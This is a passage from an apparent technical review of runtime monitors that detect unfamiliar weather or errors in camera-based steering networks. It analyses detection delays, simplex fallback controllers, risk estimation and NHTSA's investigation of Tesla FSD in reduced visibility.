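The ensembles did best overall, and an ensemble of five networks did nearly as well as one of fifty except in extreme weather. Failures were harder to predict further ahead. In milder weather, the ensemble of five predicted every failure one second ahead but only 70 per cent three seconds ahead.

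SelfOracle did worst on the faulty networks, as expected of a monitor that detects only unfamiliar images. It still predicted 82 per cent of their failures one second ahead, but only 41 per cent three seconds ahead. Compounding error may explain the difference, because the view from a car drifting off the road is unfamiliar even in sunshine. SelfOracle may therefore have detected the result of the bad steering, when little time remained to correct it.

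The ensembles' high precision may not mean that they can tell dangerous rain from harmless rain. Grewal and colleagues say they counted false alarms on sunny drives, one for each of the three sets, but elsewhere they say they measured precision in abnormal conditions. If the false alarms came only from sunny drives, a precision of 100 per cent means that the ensemble raised no alarms in familiar conditions. It would not show how often the ensemble raised an alarm in bad weather while the car was steering safely. If the failures in such a test all happened in rain, a monitor that only detected rain could also reach 100 per cent.

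The ensembles also seem to have monitored recorded drives that other networks had steered. Grewal and colleagues took the recordings from earlier work but trained new networks for the ensembles, keeping only those that drove well in familiar conditions. So when a faulty network steered badly in sunshine, the variance measured how much these well-performing networks disagreed about its camera images. Using an ensemble to monitor a separate steering network could be sensible, but it doesn't show that a network can detect its own faults.

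They also used the test recordings to choose each monitor's threshold and to pick the best of many ensemble sizes and dropout settings, which probably makes all the results look too good. Their overall ranking uses a score that weights missed failures much more heavily than false alarms, so the ensemble of five scored 87 per cent in extreme weather even though more than half of its alarms were false.

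### Should monitors be judged by the errors they catch?

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they reject, whether or not the inputs are familiar. It calls an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong. Its experiments on standard image datasets show that a monitor can detect out-of-distribution images very well and still give a false impression of safety.

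With this definition, nobody has to decide where the training distribution ends. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, uses the same definition and points out that training data often contain images the model gets wrong. A monitor that accepts everything resembling the training data will accept those errors too. According to Hodge and colleagues, errors can also arise when engineers choose the training settings with the best overall score, because the resulting network may have failed to learn one particular traffic sign.

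The main objection to training a monitor on labeled errors is that it may miss new kinds. Stocco and colleagues note that unexpected driving conditions are by definition unknown during training, because otherwise engineers would use them to train a better network. SelfOracle therefore learns only from normal driving.

The objection is a good reason to build monitors from familiar data, but it doesn't justify judging them by unfamiliarity alone. SelfOracle, for example, learns from normal driving but was evaluated by counting crashes. However, a crash count covers only the conditions someone thought to simulate. A monitor that predicts 90 per cent of failures in simulated rain and fog might predict far fewer when sunlight reflects off a flooded road. An unfamiliarity alarm is at least a sensible precaution in such a case, because nobody has evidence that the network will steer safely.

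The right balance depends on how the car responds to an alarm. If the car only slows down, an alarm in harmless rain may be acceptable, but if it stops in a motorway lane or hands control to a distracted driver, an unnecessary alarm can itself be dangerous.

### Combining the two kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues combine both approaches in a framework with three types of monitor that run in sequence. The first checks whether the system is within its ODD, using measurements such as position. The second checks whether the image resembles the training data. The third examines the model's internal values or output for signs of an error. Any monitor that uses the model's internal values counts as the third type, because an anomaly there may come from either the image or the model. Ensembles, dropout and attention monitors therefore belong to this type, even if their developers call them OOD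 detectors.

They tested the framework on their runway-finding network. The OOD monitor was their simple detector based on brightness and three other image properties. Their third monitor records the network's internal values for correct detections in training, groups them, and draws a box around each group. It rejects a new detection whose values fall outside the boxes. The network made an error on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 ordinary test images. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all the test images.

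| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues stress that they complement one another. But they also rejected 41 per cent of all the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. The last column of the table shows why the gain is so small. Errors occurred in 20.2 per cent of all images, so about 20 per cent of randomly rejected images would have errors, and the share was barely higher for the ODD and OOD monitors. Only the monitor that uses the network's internal values was much better than chance at picking out errors.

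Artificial fog and brightness show the same pattern. In the thickest fog, the network made errors on 29 per cent of the images. The OOD monitor rejected 95 per cent of all the images and so caught nearly every error, but only 30 per cent of the rejected images had one. It detected the fog but barely separated the images with errors from those without. The internal monitor rejected 17 per cent of the images, and 47 per cent of these had errors, but it missed almost three-quarters of the errors. In the strongest brightening, the OOD monitor rejected every image, which is easier to defend because the network made errors on 61 per cent of them.

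Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for such images because they consider these images rare in practice. They recommend checking for unfamiliar images first, partly because severe weather also disturbs the internal values that the third monitor relies on. They conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct results to be used in safety-critical systems.

For a steering network, the same sequence could start with a rain sensor and the ODD limits, continue with an unfamiliarity score, and end with an ensemble. The ensemble might detect bad steering in familiar weather, and the unfamiliarity score might catch glare that makes all the ensemble's networks agree on the same wrong angle. We can't predict how well this would work from the runway results, since they come from single images and a different task.

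*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different internal check, which identifies the features a landing network relies on for its prediction and rejects the prediction if they are absent. This could help when an image looks normal and the output seems confident, but the network has not detected the information required for the prediction. In a steering network, the missing feature might be the lane edge. However, the check would still accept a prediction if a bright reflection activated the lane-edge feature.

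### Guarantees based on driving performance

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) avoids image scores and tests whether a robot performs worse in its new surroundings than its training results allow. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1. From the training runs, the method calculates a limit on the average cost that holds with high probability for further runs drawn from the same distribution. It then compares this limit with the average cost of n new runs. If the new average exceeds the limit by τ, the test gives:

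p ≤ e^(−2 × n × τ²)

Suppose a drive scores 1 if the car leaves its lane and 0 otherwise, and the training results put an upper limit of 0.10 on the average score. If the car then leaves its lane on 8 of 20 drives in new weather, the average is 0.40, and τ, the amount by which it exceeds the limit, is 0.30. The p-value is at most e^(−3.6), or 0.027. If the new weather were no harder than the training conditions, this many failures would occur less than 3 per cent of the time, leaving aside the small chance that the limit itself is wrong. With 2 failures in 5 drives, τ is the same but the p-value could be as high as 0.41, which is little evidence that the new weather is harder.

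The test measures only cost, so harmless rain causes few false alarms, however strange the images look. It needs no labelled examples of the new weather and no assumption about how that weather differs from the old. It does assume that the training runs are independent draws from one distribution and the new runs are independent draws from another. Twenty stretches of road in the same shower aren't independent, since a single cause may explain all the failures. The result applies only to the conditions of the new runs, so twenty drives in moderate rain guarantee nothing about fog the following week. A test that finds no increase in cost also doesn't prove that there is none.

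The main difficulty on the road is that the test needs a measure of how badly the car is steering. If only lane departures count, the car must leave its lane several times before the test can raise an alarm, so the test would suit a test fleet deciding whether to operate in a new city better than a single car approaching a bend. Counting a less severe error, such as distance from the lane centre, would give earlier evidence, but the car would need a reliable way to measure it in weather that may also be affecting its camera.

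## Does the alarm come early enough, and what should the car do next?

A car needs warning of a steering failure while there is still time to prevent a lane departure. Something more reliable than the steering network then has to take over.

### A time budget

After the weather changes, five things must happen before the car is safe. The camera records the next image, the computer scores it, the detector gathers enough evidence for an alarm, the car switches to another controller, and that controller carries out a manoeuvre such as stopping. The table applies these steps to the β-VAE detector of Ramakrishna and colleagues, which needed an average of 12.6 images, at 13 images a second, to raise an alarm. The switching time is the control cycle of a small rover that Nesti, Salamini and colleagues tested in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The manoeuvre is an emergency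 stop on a wet road, with an assumed friction coefficient of 0.5.

| Step | Time | Distance at 0.5 m/s | Distance at 54 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next image | Up to 0.08 s | 0.04 m | 1.2 m | 2.1 m |
| Scoring the image | 0.07 s | 0.04 m | 1.1 m | 2.1 m |
| Gathering evidence | 0.97 s | 0.48 m | 14.5 m | 26.9 m |
| Switching | 0.1 s | 0.05 m | 1.5 m | 2.8 m |
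| Stopping | Depends on speed | 0.03 m | 22.9 m | 78.7 m |
| Total | | 0.64 m | 41.2 m | 112.6 m |

At the speed Ramakrishna and colleagues tested, the car travels half a metre while the detector gathers evidence; at 100 km/h, it would travel 27 metres. By the earlier drift calculation, a constant steering error of 1 degree takes a car out of its lane within about 16 metres at any speed. Above roughly 60 km/h, a car with that error would leave its lane before the alarm sounded.

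Even an alarm raised while the car is still in its lane can come too late, because the car is already turned towards the edge. At 54 km/h, 0.97 seconds after the first wrong command, the car is about 0.7 metres off-centre and points about 5 degrees away from the road's direction. If the fallback controller, which takes over after an alarm, can push the car back with a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared (a firm swerve), it would have to start within about 0.9 seconds of the first wrong command to keep the car in its lane.

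These figures are for steering that fails immediately, as it did after the sudden changes in the simulator. If rain builds up slowly, the car may have more time.

With the braking system that Cai and Koutsoukos tested, a fraction of a second can decide whether the car stops in time. In their example with familiar rain, the car started 97.6 metres from a stopped car at 26.9 metres per second and slowed down at an almost constant rate. Suppose the rain instead becomes unfamiliar after two seconds and the car stops slowing down, leaving it at 19 metres per second with 51 metres to go. The VAE detector with ten reconstructions raises an alarm after about 0.93 seconds, which leaves 34 metres. An emergency stop takes about 24 metres on a dry road and 38 on a wet one, so the car would stop in time only on the dry road. The SVDD detector with a window of 20 images takes about 0.66 seconds and leaves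 39 metres, just enough for the wet road if the brakes respond at once. Cai and Koutsoukos didn't test any response to the alarm.

### Can the computer keep up?

A detector falls behind if it takes longer to process an image than the camera takes to deliver the next one. Ramakrishna and colleagues restricted their software to about one processor core to imitate the Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The table compares the β-VAE detector with their separate rain and brightness networks, used alone or in pairs.

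| Detector | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, five latent variables | 74 ms | 2.49 GB |
| Deep SVDD, one network | 41 ms | 3.2 GB |
| Deep SVDD, two networks | 43 ms | 6.4 GB |
| VAE reconstruction error, one network | 53 ms | 3.6 GB |
| VAE reconstruction error, two networks | 57 ms | 7.2 GB |

The β-VAE detector used the least memory but was the slowest. Identifying rain or brightness as the cause used another 0.23 GB and took about 9 milliseconds, in parallel with detection. The Jetson TX2 has 8 GB of memory for everything it runs, so a pair of reconstruction networks of this size would leave little for the steering network.

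The β-VAE detector took 74 milliseconds per image on average, and the camera delivered a new image every 77 milliseconds, so some images probably took longer to process than the time available. Nesti and colleagues warn that software for running neural networks is designed to be fast on average and that its worst-case times can be much longer. They therefore measured the worst case for a network that balances a pendulum. Over 10,000 cycles, the longest time was 3.98 milliseconds, within the 4 available.

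With all 30 latent variables, the β-VAE detector took about 400 milliseconds per image, more than five times the interval between images. The encoder has to compute all 30 variables even when the detector uses only some of them, so the extra time must come from the steps after the encoder. Each additional variable adds about 12 milliseconds, which seems far too long for the short divergence formula. A more efficient program might avoid most of this extra time, and much of the 74 milliseconds as well.

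The VAE detector that Cai and Koutsoukos tested in 2020 was also too slow when it used 20 reconstructions per image. It took 75 milliseconds, but a new image arrived every 50 milliseconds. It took 19 milliseconds with 5 reconstructions and 37 with 10. Cai and Koutsoukos state that all three times are much smaller than the interval between images, which is incorrect for 20 reconstructions.

Their detection delays are counted in images, so they don't show this problem. A detector that needs 75 milliseconds for each image falls 25 milliseconds further behind with every image. After 18 images, about the average delay of this version, its alarm would be almost half a second late. It could skip every second image to keep up, but collecting the same number of images would then take twice as long.

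A slow detector can also delay the steering. In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) measured a simulated car's processing time with and without its monitors, which included a β-VAE detector and checks for blurred or blocked cameras. The monitors raised the average processing cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds, even on a desktop computer with four graphics cards. If the controls wait for the monitors, the car gets fewer than five new commands a second and travels 6 metres between them at 100 km/h. The steering network should therefore run independently of the detector.

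### An earlier alarm or fewer false ones

Gathering evidence takes by far the most time before an alarm, and engineers can reduce that time by lowering the alarm threshold. The table shows how a lower threshold would affect the detector of Ramakrishna and colleagues, which uses a threshold of 100. The calculation assumes that each strange image scores higher than all 2,000 calibration images and that the other images have typical p-values.

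| Alarm threshold | Delay if every new image is strange | Shortest run of strange images that causes an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 images | 7 images |
| 100 | 12 images | 8 images |
| 200 | 15 images | 9 images |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 200 delays a correct alarm by five images, or almost 11 metres at 100 km/h. It lets the detector process only two more strange images in a row without raising an alarm, for example when the car passes an unusual traffic sign. The gain is small because low p-values stay in the window after the sign has gone. With a threshold of 100, eight strange images cause an alarm about eight images after the last of them, so the car could brake for a sign it passed more than half a second earlier.

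Halving the window to ten images would trigger a correct alarm only about one image earlier. Cai and Koutsoukos's 2022 results show that a long window and a low threshold make the SVDD detector more sensitive, although they state the opposite.

A faster camera can shorten the delay if the extra images contain new evidence. On real recordings, the detectors of Cai and Koutsoukos needed 10 to 16 images, similar to the number in the simulator, but at 7 images a second that took 1.4 to 2.3 seconds.

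The right threshold also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The braking tests were too short to rule out a false alarm every four minutes. At that rate, someone who drives 20 hours a month would get 300 false alarms a month. If there is one dangerous cloudburst in that time, nearly every warning will be false, and the driver is likely to start ignoring them. If the car brakes hard by itself, the driver can't ignore the alarm, but the car behind may not stop in time.

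A car could use two thresholds, easing off the accelerator at the lower one and switching controllers at the higher one. A false alarm at the lower threshold would then do little harm. With thresholds of 50 and 100, however, the car would start to slow down only two images, or 0.15 seconds, before the switch.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers often base the switch on the simplex architecture. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes it as a complex, unverified controller, a safety controller, and a rule for switching between them. The complex controller, which in a car would be the steering network, usually performs better, while the safety controller is simple enough to verify. Engineers first used simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and later applied it to neural networks.

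The safety controller can guarantee safety only if it takes over in time. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) calls the set of states from which it can still succeed the recoverable region, and gives the example of a rover whose safety controller simply brakes as hard as possible:

braking distance = v² / (2 × a)

Here v is the speed and a is the maximum deceleration. The rover is in the recoverable region if this distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The switching rule predicts where the complex controller's next command would take the rover, and switches controllers if the rover would leave the region.

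At 15 metres per second on the wet road assumed in the time budget, the braking distance is about 23 metres. If the switch depends on the β-VAE alarm, the car travels 18 metres before it starts to brake, so it needs about 41 metres to stop. The braking formula would place an obstacle 30 metres away inside the recoverable region, but the car would still hit it.

An OOD alarm is also poorly suited to this kind of guarantee because it depends on how the images look, while the recoverable region depends on the car's position and speed. A car can be close to a wall on a sunny day or in the middle of an empty road in unfamiliar rain. The alarm is therefore better used as an additional reason to switch than as a replacement for checking the car's position.

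*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* uses a check that calculates everywhere the car could reach over a short time. The car switches to its fallback controller if any of these places overlap an obstacle or another vehicle's predicted positions, assuming that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can also replace the need to prove the fallback controller safe in advance. In one of its case studies, the architecture prevents collisions in groups of simulated aircraft even though the neural networks it uses sometimes give unsafe commands.

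These methods require reliable measurements of the car's position and surroundings. If the car uses the same camera to steer and to locate the lane edge, rain that obscures the camera's view may make both the steering and the safety check wrong at the same time.

### What can the car fall back on?

Slowing down is the mildest response, and it gives any other response more time. Below about 30 km/h, the example car from the time budget could detect the change, switch and stop on a wet road within the 16 metres that a 1-degree error allows. At higher speeds, something other than the failing network has to steer while the car slows down.

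A fallback controller that uses the same camera may fail in the same weather, since drops on the lens or glare could hide the lane from both controllers. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) pairs a steering network on a small car with such a controller, built with OpenCV, a library of conventional image-processing tools. This controller was not always reliable in bends at high speed, even without bad weather.

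Radar doesn't need visible light and can measure the distance to a car ahead, but it doesn't show painted lane markings, so it is more useful for braking than for steering. Rain can also degrade radar. In the simulation by Hartsell and colleagues, heavier rain made the radar signal noisier, so they modelled the radar-based emergency brake as less likely to succeed. A fallback that gets worse along with the camera may still be useful, but engineers have to test it in the conditions that cause the alarm.

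Lidar measures distances directly and works in the dark. Nesti and colleagues used it for their rover's fallback and drove the rover through a corridor about 20 metres long with two bends. When the rover came too close to a wall or obstacle, the safety controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. In one test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the controller triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In another, the team doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The controller limited the speed where necessary, and the rover finished the course.

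This was a closed-loop test on a real vehicle with a fallback that used real sensor data. However, the switch depended on lidar distances, and Nesti and colleagues left OOD detection for future work. The rover's neural network also steered by three lidar distances and used the camera only to recognize a QR code at the end of the corridor. The test shows that a simple controller can stop a rover in time, but it didn't include a camera-based network failing in bad weather. A road marked only by painted lines has no walls like those the lidar used to detect where the rover could drive.

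A human driver can handle many situations that a simple controller can't, but needs time to look up, understand the situation and steer. How long this takes varies with the driver's attention and the urgency of the warning. If it takes three seconds, the one-second detection delay means the network stays in control for four seconds. At 54 km/h, even a constant steering error of less than a tenth of a degree would take the car out of its lane in that time. A handover alone is therefore not enough after a sudden steering failure. It can work if the car predicts trouble well in advance, or if another controller keeps the car in its lane until the driver is ready.

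If no driver is available, the car has to stop. Stopping from 100 km/h on the wet road takes almost six seconds, and the car still has to steer during that time. It could follow a path planned before the images became unfamiliar, using its wheel speeds and a rotation sensor to track its position. Because of the detection delay, it would need a path from at least a second before the alarm. Following this path doesn't depend on the camera, but the position error grows with distance, and the car can't react to a new obstacle.

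Ramakrishna and colleagues avoided all these difficulties by switching to CARLA's autopilot, which doesn't need a camera, so rain can't stop it from locating the road. The demonstration shows that an alarm can trigger a switch and that an ideal controller can then drive the car. The takeover was also easy because the car had moved only half a metre since the change. A real fallback would have to rely on sensors affected by the same weather and take control of a faster car that might already be heading out of its lane.

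### When to switch back

When the rain stops, the car should eventually switch back to the steering network. Otherwise, one shower would leave it with a limited controller for the rest of the trip. *Neural Simplex Architecture* adds a separate condition for switching back, and *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) also allows switching in both directions.

Before the car switches back to the network, it should meet a stricter condition than the absence of an alarm, such as ten seconds of ordinary scores. If the β-VAE detector's total returns to zero after an alarm, it could pass the threshold again two images later in continuing heavy rain. A car that returned to the network after each reset would then alternate between the two controllers several times a second.

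*SL1-Simplex* (2020) prevents rapid switching by setting a minimum time, called the dwell time, that each controller must stay in charge. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the switching rule kept a robot within 0.9 metres of its path, as intended, but the dwell time was 12.45 seconds, so the robot spent long periods under its safer controller. On the rover, a person had to confirm that it was safe before the network could resume after an emergency stop. This precaution is reasonable in a corridor but impractical for a car that stops on a motorway with nobody inside.

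Blending the two controllers' commands can make the switch between them smoother. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* uses a weighted sum of the two steering commands, with weights learned for different parts of the track. If the network steers 4 degrees to the right, the fallback steers straight ahead and each has a weight of one half, the car steers 2 degrees to the right. This avoids a sudden jerk when both commands are reasonable. But if the network's command is wrong, half of its error remains in this example, so blending is better suited to switching back to the network than to an emergency.

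### Estimating the risk

A car could choose its response more sensibly if it knew how likely a collision was. ReSonAte, the system that Hartsell and colleagues developed, estimates this from a bow-tie diagram. The diagram starts with threats such as a pedestrian crossing the road, and then lists the barriers that should prevent each threat from becoming a collision. In their simulated car, the main barrier was the driving network and the second was the radar-based emergency brake. For each threat:

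collision rate = threat rate × (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂)

P₁ is the probability that the network handles a threat, and P₂ is the probability that the emergency brake succeeds if the network doesn't. Suppose the car meets three threats a minute. In clear weather, with P₁ at 0.95 and P₂ at 0.9, the collision rate is 0.015 a minute. If rain lowers these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.7, the rate rises to 0.36 a minute, which gives about a 30 per cent chance of at least one collision within a minute.

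The OOD detector affects the estimate through P₁. Hartsell and colleagues used 300 simulated scenarios to measure how often the network handled a slow or stopped vehicle, and fitted a curve relating the network's success to the detector's output. The blur and blockage checks also change P₁, while rain and radar faults change P₂. An unusual image therefore raises the estimated risk only to the extent that such images made the network fail in simulation.

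ReSonAte's estimates of collision rates were tested on 608 simulated drives, which averaged 0.83 collisions a minute. Drives with higher estimates had more collisions, though ReSonAte tended to overestimate rates above one a minute. Judging by the reported likelihoods, ReSonAte made the observed number of collisions about 5 per cent more probable per drive than a fixed estimate equal to the true average across all the drives. This improvement is small, but the fixed estimate had the advantage of using an average that no one could have known in advance. The test can't show whether ReSonAte's estimates would be accurate in ordinary driving, where collisions are far rarer.

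The risk calculation added only 0.3 milliseconds to the time the monitors took. However, the reported rate estimates are averages over 20 successive values, which makes them smoother but slower to respond. If a car calculated one value every 217 milliseconds, the average would cover more than four seconds. That may be fast enough to decide whether to continue a journey in worsening rain, but not to correct the steering after a sudden change in light.

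ReSonAte also assumes that the weather is known exactly, and in these tests the simulator could supply the exact values. A real car would have to measure the rain, and any measurement error would carry over to the risk estimate.

Hartsell and colleagues suggest stopping the car when the estimated risk exceeds a limit, and leave switching controllers based on risk to future work. Their diagram covers collisions with pedestrians and vehicles in the car's path, but not another driver hitting the car after it stops. To choose between stopping, slowing down and switching to another controller, the car would need to estimate the risk of each.

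## What is known about detection on real roads?

Most of the results so far, including ReSonAte's collision rates, come from simulation. Researchers have also tried detectors on real street images and on a small robot, but these tests were brief and mostly involved changes other than weather. Evidence from public roads comes mainly from a US investigation of Tesla, whose driver-assistance system includes software for detecting poor visibility.

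### Detectors on real images and a small robot

Ramakrishna and colleagues tried their β-VAE detector on a small part of nuImages, a dataset of 93,000 street images. They trained it on four scenes with medium (one to five) or high (more than five) numbers of pedestrians and vehicles. The unfamiliar test scene had 70 images of a street with pedestrians or traffic, but not both. The detector flagged 65, or 93 per cent, and missed the first five because it needed evidence from several images.

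The alarm began at the sixth image and stayed on, so the 65 flagged images count as one successful detection. The detector responded mainly to a lack of pedestrians. Its alarm was correct under the definition based on training data. But a street with fewer people is usually easier to drive along, so the alarm would have been of little use to a driver.

The test provides even less evidence about false alarms. The detector raised no alarm in the familiar scene, but its window holds 30 images and the scene had 30, so the window was full only at the last image.

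Cai and Koutsoukos ran a larger test in 2022, using recordings that Ford had made in different seasons. They trained a network similar to NVIDIA's to estimate from each image how much the car's heading was changing, a task close to steering. The training images showed freeways, overpasses and bridges under cloud, and the unfamiliar ones showed residential streets in sunshine. They ran the detectors on 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar episodes of 20 seconds each. At every setting they report, the detectors raised no false alarms and missed at most one of the 50 unfamiliar episodes.

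This is a good result for detecting unfamiliar images, but the weather and the surroundings changed together. A detector that responded only to the houses, not the sunshine, would have done just as well. Testing it on a sunny freeway and a cloudy residential street as well would have separated the two effects.

The same problem affects the network's errors, which were larger in the unfamiliar episode that Cai and Koutsoukos show. The recordings have seven images a second, so a right-angle turn that takes five seconds changes the heading by about 2.6 degrees per image. A freeway bend with a 500-metre radius, taken at 30 metres per second, changes it by only 0.5 degrees. The network could therefore have made larger errors on residential streets even under a cloudy sky.

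Cai and Koutsoukos don't say where the familiar test episodes came from. The training drive supplied 4,445 images, but 50 episodes of 140 images each total 7,000. If the episodes came from that drive, they must have overlapped and included images the detector had trained on, which would make false alarms less likely.

The most direct evidence on real changes in light is still the Boston night-driving test by Amini and colleagues, but the difference between day and night is far greater than most changes a detector must identify during a drive. Feng and colleagues tested rain detection on real street images, but the rain was artificial.

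In all these tests, the detectors processed recordings and had no influence on a car. But Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) let a β-VAE detector stop a Duckiebot, a small Duckietown robot car. According to a summary by Duckietown, the detector triggered a successful emergency stop in 87.5 per cent of trials. That could mean 7 successes in 8 trials or 35 in 40. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would be 47 to almost 100 per cent with 8 trials, and 73 to 96 per cent with 40.

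The robot had to stop for obstacles, not for a change in the weather. An obstacle fills more of the image as the robot approaches, so it becomes easier to detect. Rain and darkness affect the whole image and may stay at a level that barely affects the detector's output. Yuhas and colleagues left tests in different lighting, on corners, and at intersections to future work.

As in the simulator, lowering the threshold made the robot stop farther from the obstacle but caused more false alarms. The results also depended on the detector's speed because the robot had neither a graphics processor nor an operating system that guarantees response times.

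### What real recordings lack

Measuring detection delay requires continuous video in which the weather changes at a known moment. nuImages has two images a second, so a car at 54 km/h moves 7.5 metres between images, whereas it moves 4 centimetres in Ramakrishna and colleagues' simulated scenes. The sequences also have gaps, especially after researchers divide them into training and test sets. A detector that combines evidence from 30 consecutive images may therefore be combining views of different parts of a street, and a method based on optical flow could hardly work.

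Real recordings also rarely include measurements of rain or light. A label such as "rain" covers both drizzle and a cloudburst. If the training images have only this label, researchers can't tell how heavy the heaviest rain in them was, or at which image in a new recording the rain becomes heavier than that, though a rain gauge on the car would help.

The brightness of a scene is harder to recover from the images because the camera adjusts its exposure. A street can have similar average pixel values at noon and at dusk if the camera collects light for longer at dusk. Researchers would need to record the exposure settings or use a separate light meter.

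Real scenes that differ only in the weather are hard to find. Ramakrishna and colleagues had trouble even finding longer sequences from similar roads on sunny days. Driving the same route repeatedly would keep the buildings and lane markings the same, but the traffic, parked cars and angle of the sun would still change. A detector may respond to any of these. Ramakrishna and colleagues blame sun glare, trees and traffic lights for the slow build-up of evidence in their real images.

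### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary. In response to four crash reports, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 of how FSD deals with poor visibility.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed this evaluation, Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. It also introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognize when the camera view has become too poor and warn the driver.

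On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last investigative step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. The opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA planned to examine six more incidents that might be related.

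In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

News reports disagree about the injuries. Electrek counts one death and one injury, while FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, mentions a fatal crash and two other crashes with injuries. The table in NHTSA's document lists two "injury incidents", one injury, one fatal incident and one death. Two injury crashes besides the fatal one would mean at least two injured people, but the table lists only one. The figures fit if the two injury incidents include the fatal crash. Electrek's count is probably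 right, and the other report seems to have counted the fatal crash twice.

Tesla began to develop an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. This might mean only that the warning would have come earlier, not that the crashes would have been prevented. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

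NHTSA notes that Tesla has also said a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Tesla has not published the details, but the technique could preserve some contrast if it uses the sensor's readings before they become an ordinary image. Suppose a sensor measures light from 0 to 4,095, and conversion to an image turns every reading above 3,000 into white. A lane marking at 3,600 and asphalt at 3,200 would look identical in the image, though their original readings differ. If glare pushed both to 4,095, the original readings would be identical too. Fog and dust pose a different problem because they scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

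### What nine crashes can and can't establish

The nine crashes show that drivers sometimes get no useful warning before a collision in poor visibility. When the software warns a driver in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash and so no crash report. The nine cases are therefore almost all failures, and nobody can use them to calculate recall or how often the software fails.

The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from identifying all FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles wouldn't give a meaningful risk anyway, since some owners rarely use FSD and most driving takes place in good visibility.

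The investigation doesn't test any published detector either. The design of Tesla's software is not public, so we can't tell whether it resembles a VAE, an ensemble or a classifier trained on labelled images of fog and glare. Its failures are not evidence of how the detectors built by Ramakrishna and colleagues or by Cai and colleagues would perform in the same conditions.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, concerns a somewhat different problem from the simulator studies. It defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. NHTSA explains in a footnote that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may overcome darkness. The conditions it names are glare, fog and airborne dust, all of which it calls relatively common.

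These are mainly cases of sensor degradation. A detector of unfamiliar images can miss them if the training data include many similar images. The car would then need a detector that estimates how much of the road the camera can still show.

Fog also shows why such a detector has to react to the poor visibility itself. At 100 km/h with a visibility of 100 metres, a stopped car comes into view 3.6 seconds before impact. An emergency stop on the wet road assumed earlier takes 79 metres, which leaves less than 0.8 seconds for detection and reaction. A warning given only when the stopped car appears will probably come too late, but a warning on entering the fog could give the driver time to slow down.

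Even when the software detects a problem, the driver may not notice the warning. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had studied the effect on drivers. It also asked whether Tesla's public claims were accurate, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this may pay less attention in fog, when they may need to react quickly.

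### The information that NHTSA requested

The July letter contains 24 numbered requests. Many concern quantities that researchers also measure in simulators, such as detection delay, false alarms and misses. NHTSA asked for the number of false alarms and misses for two versions of the software, which it calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for the number of training images that show fog, glare and dust.

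Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The table gives the deadlines for the requests most relevant to detection.

| Information requested from Tesla | What it could show | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the appearance of fog or glare to detection, alert and disengagement | How much warning a driver gets | 12 August |
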